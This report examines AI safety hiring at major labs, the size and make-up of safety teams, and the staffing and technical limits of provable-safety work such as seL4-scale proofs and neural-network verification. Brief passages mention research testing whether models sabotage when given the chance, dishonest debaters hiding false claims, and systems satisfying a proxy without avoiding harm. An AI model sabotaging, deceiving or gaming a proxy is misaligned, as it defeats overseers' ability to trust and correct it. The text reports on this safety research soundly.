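By late 2025 the labs' safety work had split into two tracks, according to MATS. Research staff tested new ideas, while implementation staff built the successful ones into products. Implementation is delicate because a change that makes a model refuse more harmful requests can also make it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. The work requires years of industry experience, and the labs filled these jobs largely by transferring their own engineers. Outsiders had a better chance on the research track, particularly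 if they had specific expertise, such as in evaluating large language models.

The 2025 interviews also revealed a shortage of senior people who could supervise. A senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the quality of the work drops, so even organisations with money to spend could not hire every promising candidate. They looked instead for people who could contribute straight away with little guidance. Some larger organisations had supervisors available but could not get approval for more posts.

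Kidd described the same problem to The Cognitive Revolution. He said Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling in size every year, and he believed one of its managers had 18 direct reports. OpenAI's managers had 10 to 20. At that point, a team asks whether each candidate is good enough to justify the extra management and whether they could soon manage others.

According to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which draws on a conversation with Kidd, one cause of the shortage is that people who care about AI risk generally want to do research themselves rather than manage other people's.

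A proof engineer would have been hard to place in a team whose senior staff did not know formal verification, because the newcomer would have had to work almost unsupervised from the start. That favours established verification researchers over recent graduates, and there are fewer established researchers.

### The weight of a trusted reference

MATS found in 2025 that the strongest evidence in a candidate's favour was having already worked with the hiring manager. The next strongest was a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague with an established reputation. Managers learned more from either than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

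Because supervisors are scarce, and a bad hire takes up time that a senior researcher could have spent on someone else, managers want to know in advance how a person works. They can learn about a candidate's judgement, speed, clarity and independence from several months of shared work, but a paper with six authors reveals little about any one of them. References help only if the manager can tell how much the referee's praise means. Interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

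None of this was aimed at verification experts, and MATS does not report a case involving one, so the following example is an inference. A candidate might have spent ten years proving software correct and have glowing references from leading people in that field. A manager on an alignment team may never have heard of those referees and cannot tell how generous they usually are with praise. The candidate's papers appeared at conferences the manager does not follow. From the manager's point of view, a less accomplished applicant who spent three months on experiments with a researcher the manager knows would come with better evidence.

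If this is right, a safety team could have turned away good verification experts, or never heard from them, even if there were many. To an outsider, this would look the same as a shortage. But a manager who wanted a verification expert could have asked an expert they trusted to assess the candidate. Google DeepMind must have had some way of judging proof skills when it advertised its verified-code post. The reliance on references would have mattered most on teams where nobody was looking for a proof specialist.

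### From application to offer at Google DeepMind

Farquhar and Shah described in unusual detail how their safety team was selecting people in July 2026. Candidates applied through a US or a UK form. The team strongly encouraged them to add a note with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and another on why they wanted the job. It asked them to write bluntly and promised that a person would read the note.

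The team then screened the CVs and notes together. It found belief in its mission especially hard to judge from a CV, so applicants whose previous jobs were unrelated to extreme risks from AI needed to explain why they wanted to change direction. A verification expert could therefore make their case in plain words, but it had to cover motivation as well as skill.

Those who passed had a short screening interview, which the team designed so that long practice would not help. It contained no "leetcode", the small programming puzzles that technology companies often set. Fairly few candidates went on to about four remote interviews on a range of topics. Very few reached the last stage, a set of conversations to match them with a team. The process usually took at least a couple of months.

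Candidates could use AI coding agents without limit in every engineering interview, and the team expected most of those who didn't to fail. The interviews therefore tested whether someone could direct an agent and recognise bad output more than whether they could write code unaided. This may have helped specialists who reasoned well about programs but had little practice with machine-learning tools, though it would not have helped them decide which experiment to run.

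Other companies also changed their tests. In January 2026 Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that some had begun to allow AI in coding interviews because their staff used it all the time at work. He still thought candidates needed a good piece of finished research and references from trusted people. Farquhar and Shah do not mention references, but an endorsement could affect how a screener reads a CV.

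### Fellowships as a hiring route

Fellowships help newcomers get the two things Kidd listed. A fellow works with an established researcher for several months on a project, after which the researcher can vouch for them, and the fellow often publishes a paper. Kidd told Into AI Safety that employers also regularly ask MATS whom to hire, and that it recommends fellows who have done well.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS accepted about 7 per cent of those who completed a full application to a recent round, and that Anthropic's own fellowship accepted about 2 per cent. He said that 80 per cent of the 446 people who had been through MATS by then had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, counting independent researchers living on grants. By September 2026, 631 people had been through the programme, and MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reported that 75 per cent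 of alumni worked in alignment, transparency and security. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among their employers but does not give the number who went to each.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay made a rough outside check of 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS. He also found that about 80 per cent still worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. When a reader asked about frontier labs, he estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5 per cent, worked at one outside its safety teams. Clay judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety. The true share could be lower, because people who leave a field may be less likely to list its fellowships online.

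Anthropic's fellowship leads more directly to a job at a lab. It began as a pilot in which Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 people for six months. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and over 35 per cent of those in past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on AI safety, according to Anthropic's call for its January 2027 cohort. The company does not say how many fellows had finished, so the number it hired is uncertain. It is probably several dozen, which is a large intake for one company's safety teams.

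Formal-methods experts could apply for Anthropic's fellowship, which did not require a PhD, publications or machine learning experience. Anthropic said it cared much more about the ability to carry out research than about credentials, and past fellows had come from mathematics, physics and cybersecurity. But fellows spent their four months on empirical questions, choosing from projects that Anthropic's researchers proposed. In its January 2026 posting, Anthropic wanted people who were keen to move into full-time empirical safety research. A formal-methods expert could have earned a trusted reference through the fellowship, but it would have been for running experiments.

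The scoring system for MATS's summer 2026 round shows how little a mathematical background could count for on the way in. An unsigned analysis of MATS data gives the formula for the programme's empirical track, which graders based on language models applied to each application:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

MATS based 35 per cent of an applicant's total score on technical execution, which it divided into machine-learning engineering (50 per cent), software engineering (30 per cent) and mathematics (20 per cent). Mathematics therefore made up 7 per cent of the total score, and machine-learning engineering 17.5 per cent. Research made up another 50 per cent, but MATS multiplied the research score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was adjacent to their chosen projects, and by 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant with full marks for research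 would lose 20 points out of 100 if MATS classed their experience as distant, while full marks in mathematics would add only 7.

The analysis does not show how MATS classified verification research, and MATS did not use the formula for its separate theory track. Mentors also made the final choice among the roughly 600 applicants who advanced on their scores. MATS is not a lab, but if labs hired many of their newcomers from programmes that scored applicants this way, specialists in proofs were at a disadvantage before any lab considered them.

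It is harder to tell how much the fellowships themselves helped people get jobs. The same analysis reports a survey of 123 MATS alumni from 2025, in which 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills were the most common answer, but the other three all make a candidate more visible or credible to an employer. The survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more willing to answer.

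### The expected shift towards people who set agendas

Late in 2025 managers still preferred Iterators, but many expected that to change. Some lab teams told MATS that AI had completely changed how they worked within three years, and they were moving towards agents that build whole features on their own. Senior engineers benefited much more from these tools than junior ones because they could spot poorly designed code and tell the agent how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted the code as generated, and someone else had to rewrite it later.

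Interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also thought Connectors, now meaning people who create entirely new research paradigms, would become more valuable within two years as AI took over the daily work of running experiments. The definition had shifted slightly since 2024, when the earlier report stressed the link between theory and experiment.

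MATS's statements on this varied. In January 2026 Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Amplifiers would probably be the most sought-after type within a year or two, since someone would have to manage all the people and agents. Other leading figures still saw no need for Connectors. Kidd told Into AI Safety that those who had founded their own research programmes said they had more ideas than they could use and needed people to carry them out.

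A move towards hiring Connectors would suit verification experts with their own plans for applying proofs to AI systems more than those who wanted to join someone else's project. It comes too late to explain much of the hiring between 2020 and 2026, when managers mostly wanted help with their existing agendas.

The forecasts are also largely untested. In 2024 the interviewees' predictions differed. When a reader of the later report asked how well the earlier one had held up, its author replied that MATS had not formally checked. He thought the three types were still sound but that labs' priorities were shifting. In his view, labs still wanted Iterators, though they admitted that AI would largely replace Iterators' skills within a few years. They increasingly looked for someone who was part Connector or had exceptional research taste. He called the predictions "directionally correct, but subject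 to change" and suggested looking again in two years.

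## Who worked on the teams

Until at least 2025, the safety teams at the three labs probably had a few dozen members each. The labs do not publish regular figures, so these estimates come from current and former staff and from outsiders who counted profiles and web pages. There is even less public information about what the members studied before they joined.

### How large the teams were

Google DeepMind has come closest to giving its own figure for the size of its safety team. In August 2024 its AGI Safety and Alignment team reported that it had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent so far in 2024. When a reader asked for the headcount, the team answered that anything between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where the team's boundaries were drawn. That range leaves out DeepMind staff who worked on present-day safety or on making models harder to trick. The two growth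 rates combine to a factor of about 1.9 (1.39 × 1.37), which implies that the team had roughly 16 to 26 members at the start of 2023.

OpenAI's safety staff grew and then shrank. Its alignment team had seven members when Christiano advertised for more in 2020. Rohin Shah, who leads the DeepMind team, guessed in February 2025 that OpenAI's safety team had been about the size of his own before people started to leave. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, left in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) listed three other departures that year. That August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, that nearly half the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. If Shah and Kokotajlo were both right, a team of 30 to 50 would have shrunk to little more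 than 15 to 25. However, Kokotajlo may have counted a different group of people than Shah did, and he had left OpenAI that spring.

An outside estimate from September 2025 counted 40 people working full-time on technical safety at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he called an intuitive guess. One reader thought DeepMind's team already had more than 40 members, and another was surprised that the numbers for DeepMind and Anthropic were so low.

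The estimates published in March 2026 were much higher. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gave what she called a rough estimate of how the companies divided their staff. The labs declined to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. According to Mint's reprint of her column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm identified 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3 per cent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

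Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, including security and efforts to stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis. It also counted fellows on temporary contracts and outsiders who reported bugs for rewards. All three main labs still called the estimates too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety was part of every key team's work.

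| Lab | Date | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2020 | 7 | The team's hiring post |
| Google DeepMind | August 2024 | 30 to 50 | The team's reply to a reader |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | Nearly half of long-term safety staff gone | Kokotajlo, in Goldman |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | 40 | Outside count of full-time technical staff |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | 30 | The same count |
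| OpenAI | September 2025 | 15 | The same count |
| Anthropic | March 2026 | 119 | Glass.ai, in Mint |
| The three labs and xAI | March 2026 | 373 | Glass.ai, in Mint |

Growth alone probably does not explain why the second Anthropic figure is three times the first. Kidd of MATS said the company's Alignment Science team was tripling every year. At that rate, a team of 40 in September 2025 would have grown to about 69 six months later (40 × √3). The other 50 or so people were more likely counted because the second figure uses a broader definition.

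Team size affects how much one can infer from a missing skill. Suppose one in twenty of the people a lab might hire had a background in formal methods, and the lab neither sought nor avoided them. A team of 15 would have no one with this background about 46 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁵), and a team of 40 about 13 per cent of the time (0.95⁴⁰). OpenAI's team in 2025 could easily have had no one with this background by chance.

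### Researchers by agenda

The outside count from September 2025 covered the whole field and found the equivalent of about 620 full-time technical researchers at 68 active organisations. The three labs' 85 people made up about 14 per cent of that total. The largest categories of organisation, by type of research, were interpretability, safety work on language models, and a miscellaneous group of mostly experimental research.

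The category "provably safe AI" contained one person, who worked at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. Four more people worked on theoretical AI safety, and eight on agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals. These 13 people made up about 2 per cent of the field.

That share is probably too low. ARIA mostly pays researchers who work elsewhere, and the author gave each organisation a single category. He listed Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero as miscellaneous and Max Tegmark's research group as interpretability, although both men co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Reclassifying all 15 of their people would raise the share to about 4.5 per cent. The single-category rule also makes the count useless for finding out what different people within a lab work on, because everyone at Anthropic is listed under interpretability.

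The count is also especially likely to omit verification researchers. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at Berkeley, pointed out that many people do relevant work at institutions that don't call themselves AI safety organisations. He put his centre's technical staff at 18, compared with 10 in the count. A professor who proves properties of neural networks in an ordinary computer science department might not be included at all. Even so, researchers who build mathematical guarantees for AI were evidently a small minority throughout the field, not only at the labs.

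### What the members had studied

Apart from Anthropic's company-wide figures on PhDs and machine-learning experience, the evidence on members' earlier training consists of individual careers. *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (Filan, 2025) is an interview with a researcher who, with many others, wrote DeepMind's long paper that year setting out its safety plans. Albanie had been an assistant professor working on computer vision. His background is consistent with a team of machine-learning researchers, but it is a single example.

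Looking up the doctorates of everyone named on a safety team's papers would give a larger sample, but a skewed one, because safety teams often publish with people they don't employ. In the year to February 2025, members of DeepMind's team supervised about 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers. The team had no more than about 50 members, so a count of the people on its papers could include as many outsiders as members. Large planning papers may also have contributors from other parts of the company.

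A person's PhD field also doesn't always show whether they know formal methods. Computer science departments award the same degree for work on image recognition and program verification. Leike wrote his thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, so a tally of PhD fields would miss his earlier research on proving things about programs.

Some of those outside researchers later joined a lab. Farquhar and Shah report that many of the people DeepMind's team has advised now work full-time on safety, some at Google DeepMind and many at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. So the same person could be an outside author on a DeepMind paper and, a year or two later, a member of Anthropic's team.

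### Which skills the work used

Publications are a better guide to the skills that a team uses than to those its members have. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe two years of output from DeepMind's AGI safety team under seven headings:

- agent control and monitorability
- deep alignment (aligning current Gemini models in ways that should carry over to later ones)
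- interpretability
- amplified oversight
- alignment evaluations
- frontier safety
- causal alignment

The summary includes no work on formal verification of AI systems, although DeepMind had earlier employed a group that worked on verifying neural networks.

Most of the work is experimental. For example, the team places models in realistic situations where they could sabotage something and records whether they do. The interpretability researchers had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into parts people can understand. After mostly disappointing results on practical tasks, they moved most of their effort to other topics. The team's researchers could evidently change methods in response to evidence, at least from one kind of experiment to another.

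The summary includes some mathematics. The team defined "opaque serial depth", a measure of how much step-by-step reasoning a model could do without writing it down. In its work on causality, the team proved that an agent competent at a wide enough range of tasks must have learned a model of its world, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's behaviour.

The work on debate between AI systems also includes theorems. Shah explained to a reader that a debate theorem generally shows that if the designers set up the game in a certain way, answering honestly will beat every other strategy. Proving this is difficult because a dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones. At least one of the resulting claims is false, but the honest opponent cannot tell which.

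The team's answer to this problem is prover-estimator debate. The opponent estimates the probability that each claim is true, rather than having to find the false one, and the first debater must challenge an estimate it considers unreasonable. A dishonest debater cannot do this reliably, because it has made the claims too obscure to judge.

These results are about idealised games and agents, whereas formal verification would have to deal with a particular trained model. A logician might be good at both, but debate research needs people who can invent a game and analyse its incentives more than people who can maintain a long machine-checked proof about software. Shah and Farquhar report that even on debate, most of the effort goes into experiments, which the team has not yet published.

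DeepMind's way of choosing projects may have made a rare skill hard to use. In February 2025 Shah wrote that he generally did not assign people to topics. Team members could work on what they liked if they convinced him that it could plausibly make AI safer and found enough collaborators to keep it moving. Someone with a background in proofs could propose a verification project, but a team's only proof engineer might have struggled to find anyone to work with, while a colleague with an idea for an experiment could have asked almost anybody.

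### Four careers

Jan Leike, Geoffrey Irving, Scott Aaronson and Anca Dragan all came to the labs with backgrounds in proof, theory or robotics, and all became known there for other work. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how many such people the labs had.

Leike has the closest connection to formal verification. Before he worked on alignment, he published research on proving automatically that programs terminate, meaning that they eventually stop. The usual method is to find a ranking function, a quantity f that cannot fall below zero while the program is still looping and that drops by at least 1 on every pass:

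f(s) ≥ 0 and f(s′) ≤ f(s) − 1,

where s is the program's state before a pass and s′ its state afterwards. Take a loop that keeps subtracting y from x for as long as x is positive, where y is at least 1. Here f can simply be x. A quantity that falls by at least 1 each time cannot stay above zero forever, so the loop must stop. For harder programs, software searches for a suitable f.

Leike went on to lead alignment research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He co-led Superalignment when OpenAI aimed its recruiting at machine-learning researchers. He would have known what verification involves and could have judged whether an applicant was good at it, so ignorance of the field cannot be why Superalignment did not recruit from it. He may have thought that the methods would not work on large neural networks, or that good people would be too hard to find, but his career alone does not show which.

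Irving's early work combined theorem proving with machine learning. Programs that search for proofs may have tens of thousands of known theorems to draw on, and the search becomes unmanageable if they try to use them all. DeepMath (2016), which Irving co-wrote, trained neural networks to predict which theorems would help prove a given statement, then passed the most promising ones to the prover. This took a good understanding of automated proof, but the new part was the machine learning. Counting Irving simply as a formal-methods expert would therefore overstate how much his background differed from those of the labs' usual hires.

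Irving helped develop debate at OpenAI and continued to work on it at DeepMind. He later worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Reed (2026) introduced him as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation. Debate drew partly on his mathematical training, since the case for it includes theorems about which strategies win. The 2022 hiring post he wrote with Shah is more telling, because the specialists they invited from outside machine learning were cognitive scientists, although Irving knew people in automated theorem proving and could have found out whether any of them were available.

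Aaronson is less clearly a formal-methods expert, because his field is computational complexity, the study of how much computing different problems require. Complexity theorists prove theorems but seldom use proof assistants or verify software. He joined OpenAI in 2022, on leave from his university, to work on the theory of AI safety. His main project there was a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that would let OpenAI recognise text from its own models.

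The scheme changes how a model picks its next word. Ordinarily the model gives each candidate word i a probability pᵢ and draws one at random. In Aaronson's version, a function with a secret key turns the preceding words into a random-looking number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for every candidate, and the model picks the word with the largest value of

rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

If the numbers behave as if random, the model still picks each word with probability exactly pᵢ, so a reader without the key notices nothing. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and see that the chosen words tend to have high ones. For example, when two words are equally likely, the model picks the one with the larger number, which averages 2/3 rather than the 1/2 expected by chance. Over several hundred words, this difference becomes unmistakable.

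The watermarking work used Aaronson's training, and the scheme comes with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee covers only where a text came from, so a watermarked answer can still be false or dangerous. His time at OpenAI shows that a lab would take on an eminent theorist from outside machine learning, but not that it would have taken on a less famous one or that it had a verification project for him.

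Dragan came to Google DeepMind from robotics, which is closer to control theory than the other three people's backgrounds are. At Berkeley she studied how robots should act around people, and some of her research with control engineers dealt with keeping a robot at a safe distance from a person whose movements it cannot predict exactly. Much of her other work was on how a machine can infer people's preferences from their actions, which is close to the central problem of alignment and relies more on machine learning than on proofs of stability. This experience could explain her move to AI safety even if there was no demand for control theory.

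By August 2024 she was leading DeepMind's safety and alignment organisation, which included the AGI safety team, Gemini Safety and a group working on how to align models with people who hold different values. She was senior enough to argue for research based on control theory and would have known whom to approach. Two years later, the AGI safety team summarised its work and used "control" only to mean AI control, not control theory.

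## What people a provable-safety agenda needs

A provable-safety project needs people to model the system's surroundings, write the specification, build or train the system, prove that it meets the specification, and update the proof as the system changes. No single profession covers all five tasks, and the labs already employ people for some of them.

### Five steps and the people who do them

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to drive a delivery cart along its corridors without ever hitting anyone. A control engineer would start by writing equations for how the cart responds to its motor and brakes. The people in the corridor are harder to describe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests specifying a set of things a person might do and requiring a safety proof to hold for all of them. Statisticians could help build this set from data on how people walk, and nurses could point out cases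 it leaves out, such as a patient fainting.

A formal-methods specialist would then turn "never hit anyone" into a statement about positions and speeds. The same paper proposes a "rulebook" for self-driving cars, which is a set of rules with an order of priority. The specialist could write that order in a formal language, but the hospital would have to decide whether the cart may brake hard enough to spill its medicines.

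Machine-learning engineers, whom the labs already hire, would build the system. They would have to learn some verification, though, because it is often impossible to prove much about a network designed only for accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes image classifiers trained to withstand small changes to the pixels. One classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, but a verifier could prove that the answer would stay correct for only 66.0 per cent of the images if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Narrowing these gaps requires people who understand both training and verification.

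The proof needs several kinds of expert. Proof engineers would verify the cart's ordinary software, control theorists would analyze its motion, and researchers in neural-network verification would handle any trained component. Years of experience with Isabelle may give someone little advantage in verifying neural networks, because the best tools of 2026 use graphics chips to compute numerical bounds.

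Once the cart is in service, both its software and the hospital will change. A new ramp can make the model wrong even if nobody has touched the code. Proof engineers would repair the proof after each software change. Other engineers would monitor whether the cart still moved as the model predicted, and switch to a simpler backup controller if it did not.

The table compares these needs with the fifteen safety adverts from the three labs.

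| Step | Main specialists | Did the safety adverts ask for them? |
|---|---|---|
| Model the surroundings | Control engineers; statisticians; machine-learning researchers; experts on the setting | Machine-learning researchers often, statisticians rarely, control engineers never |
| Write the specification | Formal-methods specialists; people who answer for the outcome | No |
| Build or train the system | Machine-learning engineers | Yes |
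| Prove that it complies | Proof engineers; control theorists; neural-network verification researchers | No |
| Maintain the proof | Proof engineers; software engineers | Software engineers only |

### The labour behind seL4

The best-known measure of the work in a large proof comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel. This kind of kernel is the core program through which other software uses a computer's hardware, unlike the chip kernels in Anthropic's security advert. The seL4 team proved in Isabelle that the kernel's code does only what its specification allows. Zhang (2026) explains in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that the proof connects an abstract specification to a more detailed one that a computer can run, and then to the C code. At each step, the team had to show that the more detailed version does nothing that the more abstract one forbids.

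Jane Street, a trading firm that long considered formal methods too expensive for most of its own software, puts the effort at 25 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, with about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. That makes roughly 200,000 lines of proof (23 × 8,700). Suppose a lab wanted the same standard of proof for 50,000 lines of ordinary code around a model, such as software that checks the model's actions before they take effect. At seL4's rate, the work would take

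25 × 50,000 / 8,700 ≈ 144 person-years,

or about 29 people for five years. They would write about 1.15 million lines of proof.

Twenty-nine people is about the size of Google DeepMind's whole AGI safety team in 2024 and 2025, by the lower estimates, and about twice the outside estimate of OpenAI's technical safety staff in September 2025. That is a small share of a large company's payroll, but 50,000 lines is also a small amount of code for a frontier lab. Anthropic's engineers wrote in 2021 of experiments that need hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines. At the same rate, half a million lines would take more than 1,400 person-years.

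The amount of work that went into seL4 itself is uncertain. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives about 22 person-years. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, gives about 12 person-years for 8,500 lines, at an estimated $350 a line. The lower count covers only "non-recurring engineering" and seems to leave out research and tools that a later project could reuse.

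The simple multiplication may also underestimate the effort. According to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, effort on seL4 grew in proportion to proof length, and proof length grew with the square of the length of the property being proved. A property twice as long therefore needs about four times the work. If property length grew in proportion to code size, a system 5.75 times the size of seL4 would take about 33 times the effort.

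| Assumption | Person-years for 50,000 lines | People needed for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 person-years for 8,500 lines | 71 | 14 |
| 22 person-years for 8,700 lines | 126 | 25 |
| 25 person-years for 8,700 lines | 144 | 29 |
| The same 25, growing with the square of size | 826 | 165 |

Engineers can avoid most of that growth by dividing the system into modules with short specifications and proving each one separately. The designers of the operating system in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* chose this approach. This approach makes the estimate of 144 person-years more plausible, but it requires software architects who know verification, because they have to plan the software around the proof from the start.

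Other projects have had very different ratios of proof to code. CompCert, a verified compiler, has about 32,000 lines of proof for 6,000 lines of compiler, or just over five to one, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). *SafeJIT* (2026) reports about 75 lines of Lean for every line of C in an engine that translates programs into machine code as they run. The ratio is that high partly because its developers proved the engine correct for two kinds of processor. It was 45 to one before they optimised the engine for speed. A line of Lean and a line of Isabelle may take different amounts of work, so these ratios cannot be converted directly into staff numbers.

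Proofs have to be updated when the program changes. Adding a new way for programs to reply to each other in seL4 took about a person-year of re-verification, or 4 per cent of the original 25 person-years. If a lab made one change of that size every month, it would need a dozen proof engineers for maintenance alone. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* quotes an old objection that a fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying a program if the program stayed the same. Good design reduces the re-verification work. SafeJIT's developers compile each code generator as a separate function, so after a change to one function, Lean mostly has to re-check only that function's proof.

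The 29 people would not be interchangeable either. *QED at Large* lists problems researchers found in large proof projects, including bringing in new proof engineers, managing the work and maintaining the proof. The seL4 developers concluded that a proof assistant made it feasible to verify and re-verify systems of around 10,000 lines. A project five times as large would go beyond that experience.

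All the estimates based on seL4 are for the effort of writing proofs by hand. Software that writes proofs could reduce that effort a great deal, but people would still have to decide what to prove.

### What a control theorist contributes

Control theorists can often guarantee safety with much less labour, because they prove things about a few equations instead of thousands of lines of code. In the hospital example, let x be the cart's position along a corridor in metres, and suppose it must never pass the 10-metre mark, where patients are waiting. The controller sets the cart's velocity u directly:

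dx/dt = u.

The control theorist chooses a function h that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. Here h = 10 − x, the distance left. The next step is to limit how fast h may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −0.5h.

Because h falls exactly as fast as x rises, dh/dt equals −u, and the condition becomes

u ≤ 0.5 × (10 − x).

At x = 8, the cart may move forward at up to 1 metre per second. At x = 9.5, the limit is 0.25, and at the mark it is zero. The condition implies that h(t) is always at least h(0) × e^(−0.5t). If h starts above zero, it therefore stays above zero, and the cart never reaches the mark. The function h is a control barrier function.

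The guarantee holds however the AI system produces its commands. A neural network that nobody understands could output a command of 3 metres per second at x = 8, and a small piece of ordinary software would cut it to 1. Engineers would have to verify that software, but not the network. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) combines such a condition with a performance goal in one optimisation problem, so the controller meets the goal only as far as safety allows.

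All of this depends on knowing the dynamics, meaning how the system moves in response to each command. Suppose the floor slopes and adds 0.2 metres per second that the theorist left out:

dx/dt = u + 0.2.

A cart that kept driving at the permitted limit would now cross the mark and settle at 10.4 metres, among the patients. The proof would still be valid, but only for a level floor. If the theorist knew that the slope added at most 0.2, subtracting 0.2 from the speed limit would restore the guarantee. Xu and colleagues study how well barrier functions tolerate such errors in the equations. Someone still has to supply the equations and honestly estimate how wrong they might be.

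Finding the function also takes much more skill for real machines than in the corridor example. A cart's brakes have a maximum force and change its speed gradually, so the controller can't simply choose a velocity. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) extends the method to such cases, with examples that include car safety systems and a robot walking across stepping stones.

### Why the skills do not transfer directly to a chatbot

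A control theorist would not know what to use as x for a large language model. The cart's state is a position, while the state of a conversation includes what the user knows, wants and will do next. No accepted equation describes how an answer changes any of these. The theorist could allow for every possible reaction, as with the people in the corridor, but that would rule out nearly everything the chatbot might write, because some possible user could do harm with almost any useful answer.

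A proof engineer would have a different difficulty, because there is no agreed specification of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers requiring that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, which avoids having to predict the consequences. But verifying this requires reading the model's beliefs reliably from its internal workings, which is an unsolved problem in interpretability. Developers could instead choose a measurable proxy, such as whether an answer contains a banned phrase, but a capable system trained on the proxy may learn to satisfy it without avoiding the harm.

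Ladner and colleagues describe a competition problem that shows how far a formal specification of language can currently go. Its designers wanted guarantees about medical chatbots and about chatbots that disclose they are not human. They collected sentences, generated variants with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. For each original sentence, they drew the smallest box in that 30-dimensional space that contained all its variants. The verifier then had to prove that a small classifier gives the correct label to every point in the box.

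This proof is about a real network, but one with only about 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers set in training). It does not cover the language model that produced the 30 numbers, or a variant that falls outside the box. Such a classifier could screen questions before they reach a chatbot, but it could not show that the chatbot's answer was good advice.

There are too many possible prompts to check them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that sees only a model's answers may, in the worst case, have to try every prompt. Proofs become practical when the prompts follow a pattern that a short formula can describe, but open conversation does not. Another approach is to limit how much a small change in a model's input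 can change its output. The same paper argues that these limits become too loose over many layers and interfere with the abrupt switches in attention that the model needs to carry out algorithms.

### How large a network the verifiers can handle

Verifiers for neural networks check a whole range of allowed inputs at once by calculating, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates the main difficulty with two inputs, a and b, that each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next layer adds the results. The true output is 2a, which lies between −2 and 2. A simple verifier doesn't track that both results depend on the same inputs. It adds their separate ranges, each from −2 to 2, and gets a range from −4 to 4. If the specification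 required an output below 3, the network would meet it, but the verifier could not prove that.

The errors accumulate as the network gets deeper. Better verifiers track how each result depends on the original inputs, and split the range into smaller parts when the answer is unclear. The number of parts can grow exponentially. For networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit that replaces negative numbers with zero, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

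In the 2026 competition, networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, and its problems ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182, but the track used only problem sets that at least half the entrants had voted to include.

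The competition's problems on vision transformers are more relevant to language models, which usually have a similar architecture. The two networks in these problems had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classified about 60 per cent of test images correctly. Their designers had cut the number of layers and simplified the structure to make verification possible. Some entrants have begun work on verifying large GPT models, so the competition may not show the limit of current research.

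Estimates of the largest network that can be verified differ because they concern different properties. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the limit at about 10 million parameters and calls all current large language models "effectively unverifiable". *Veriphi* (2026) reports testing whether the answers of a logistics model with 105.8 million parameters would survive changes of up to 5 per cent in the problem data. The tool verified four of the ten sampled problems. Current tools that verify networks as running code, including the rounding errors of computer arithmetic, can handle only much smaller networks, with about 64 to 512 neurons at most, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

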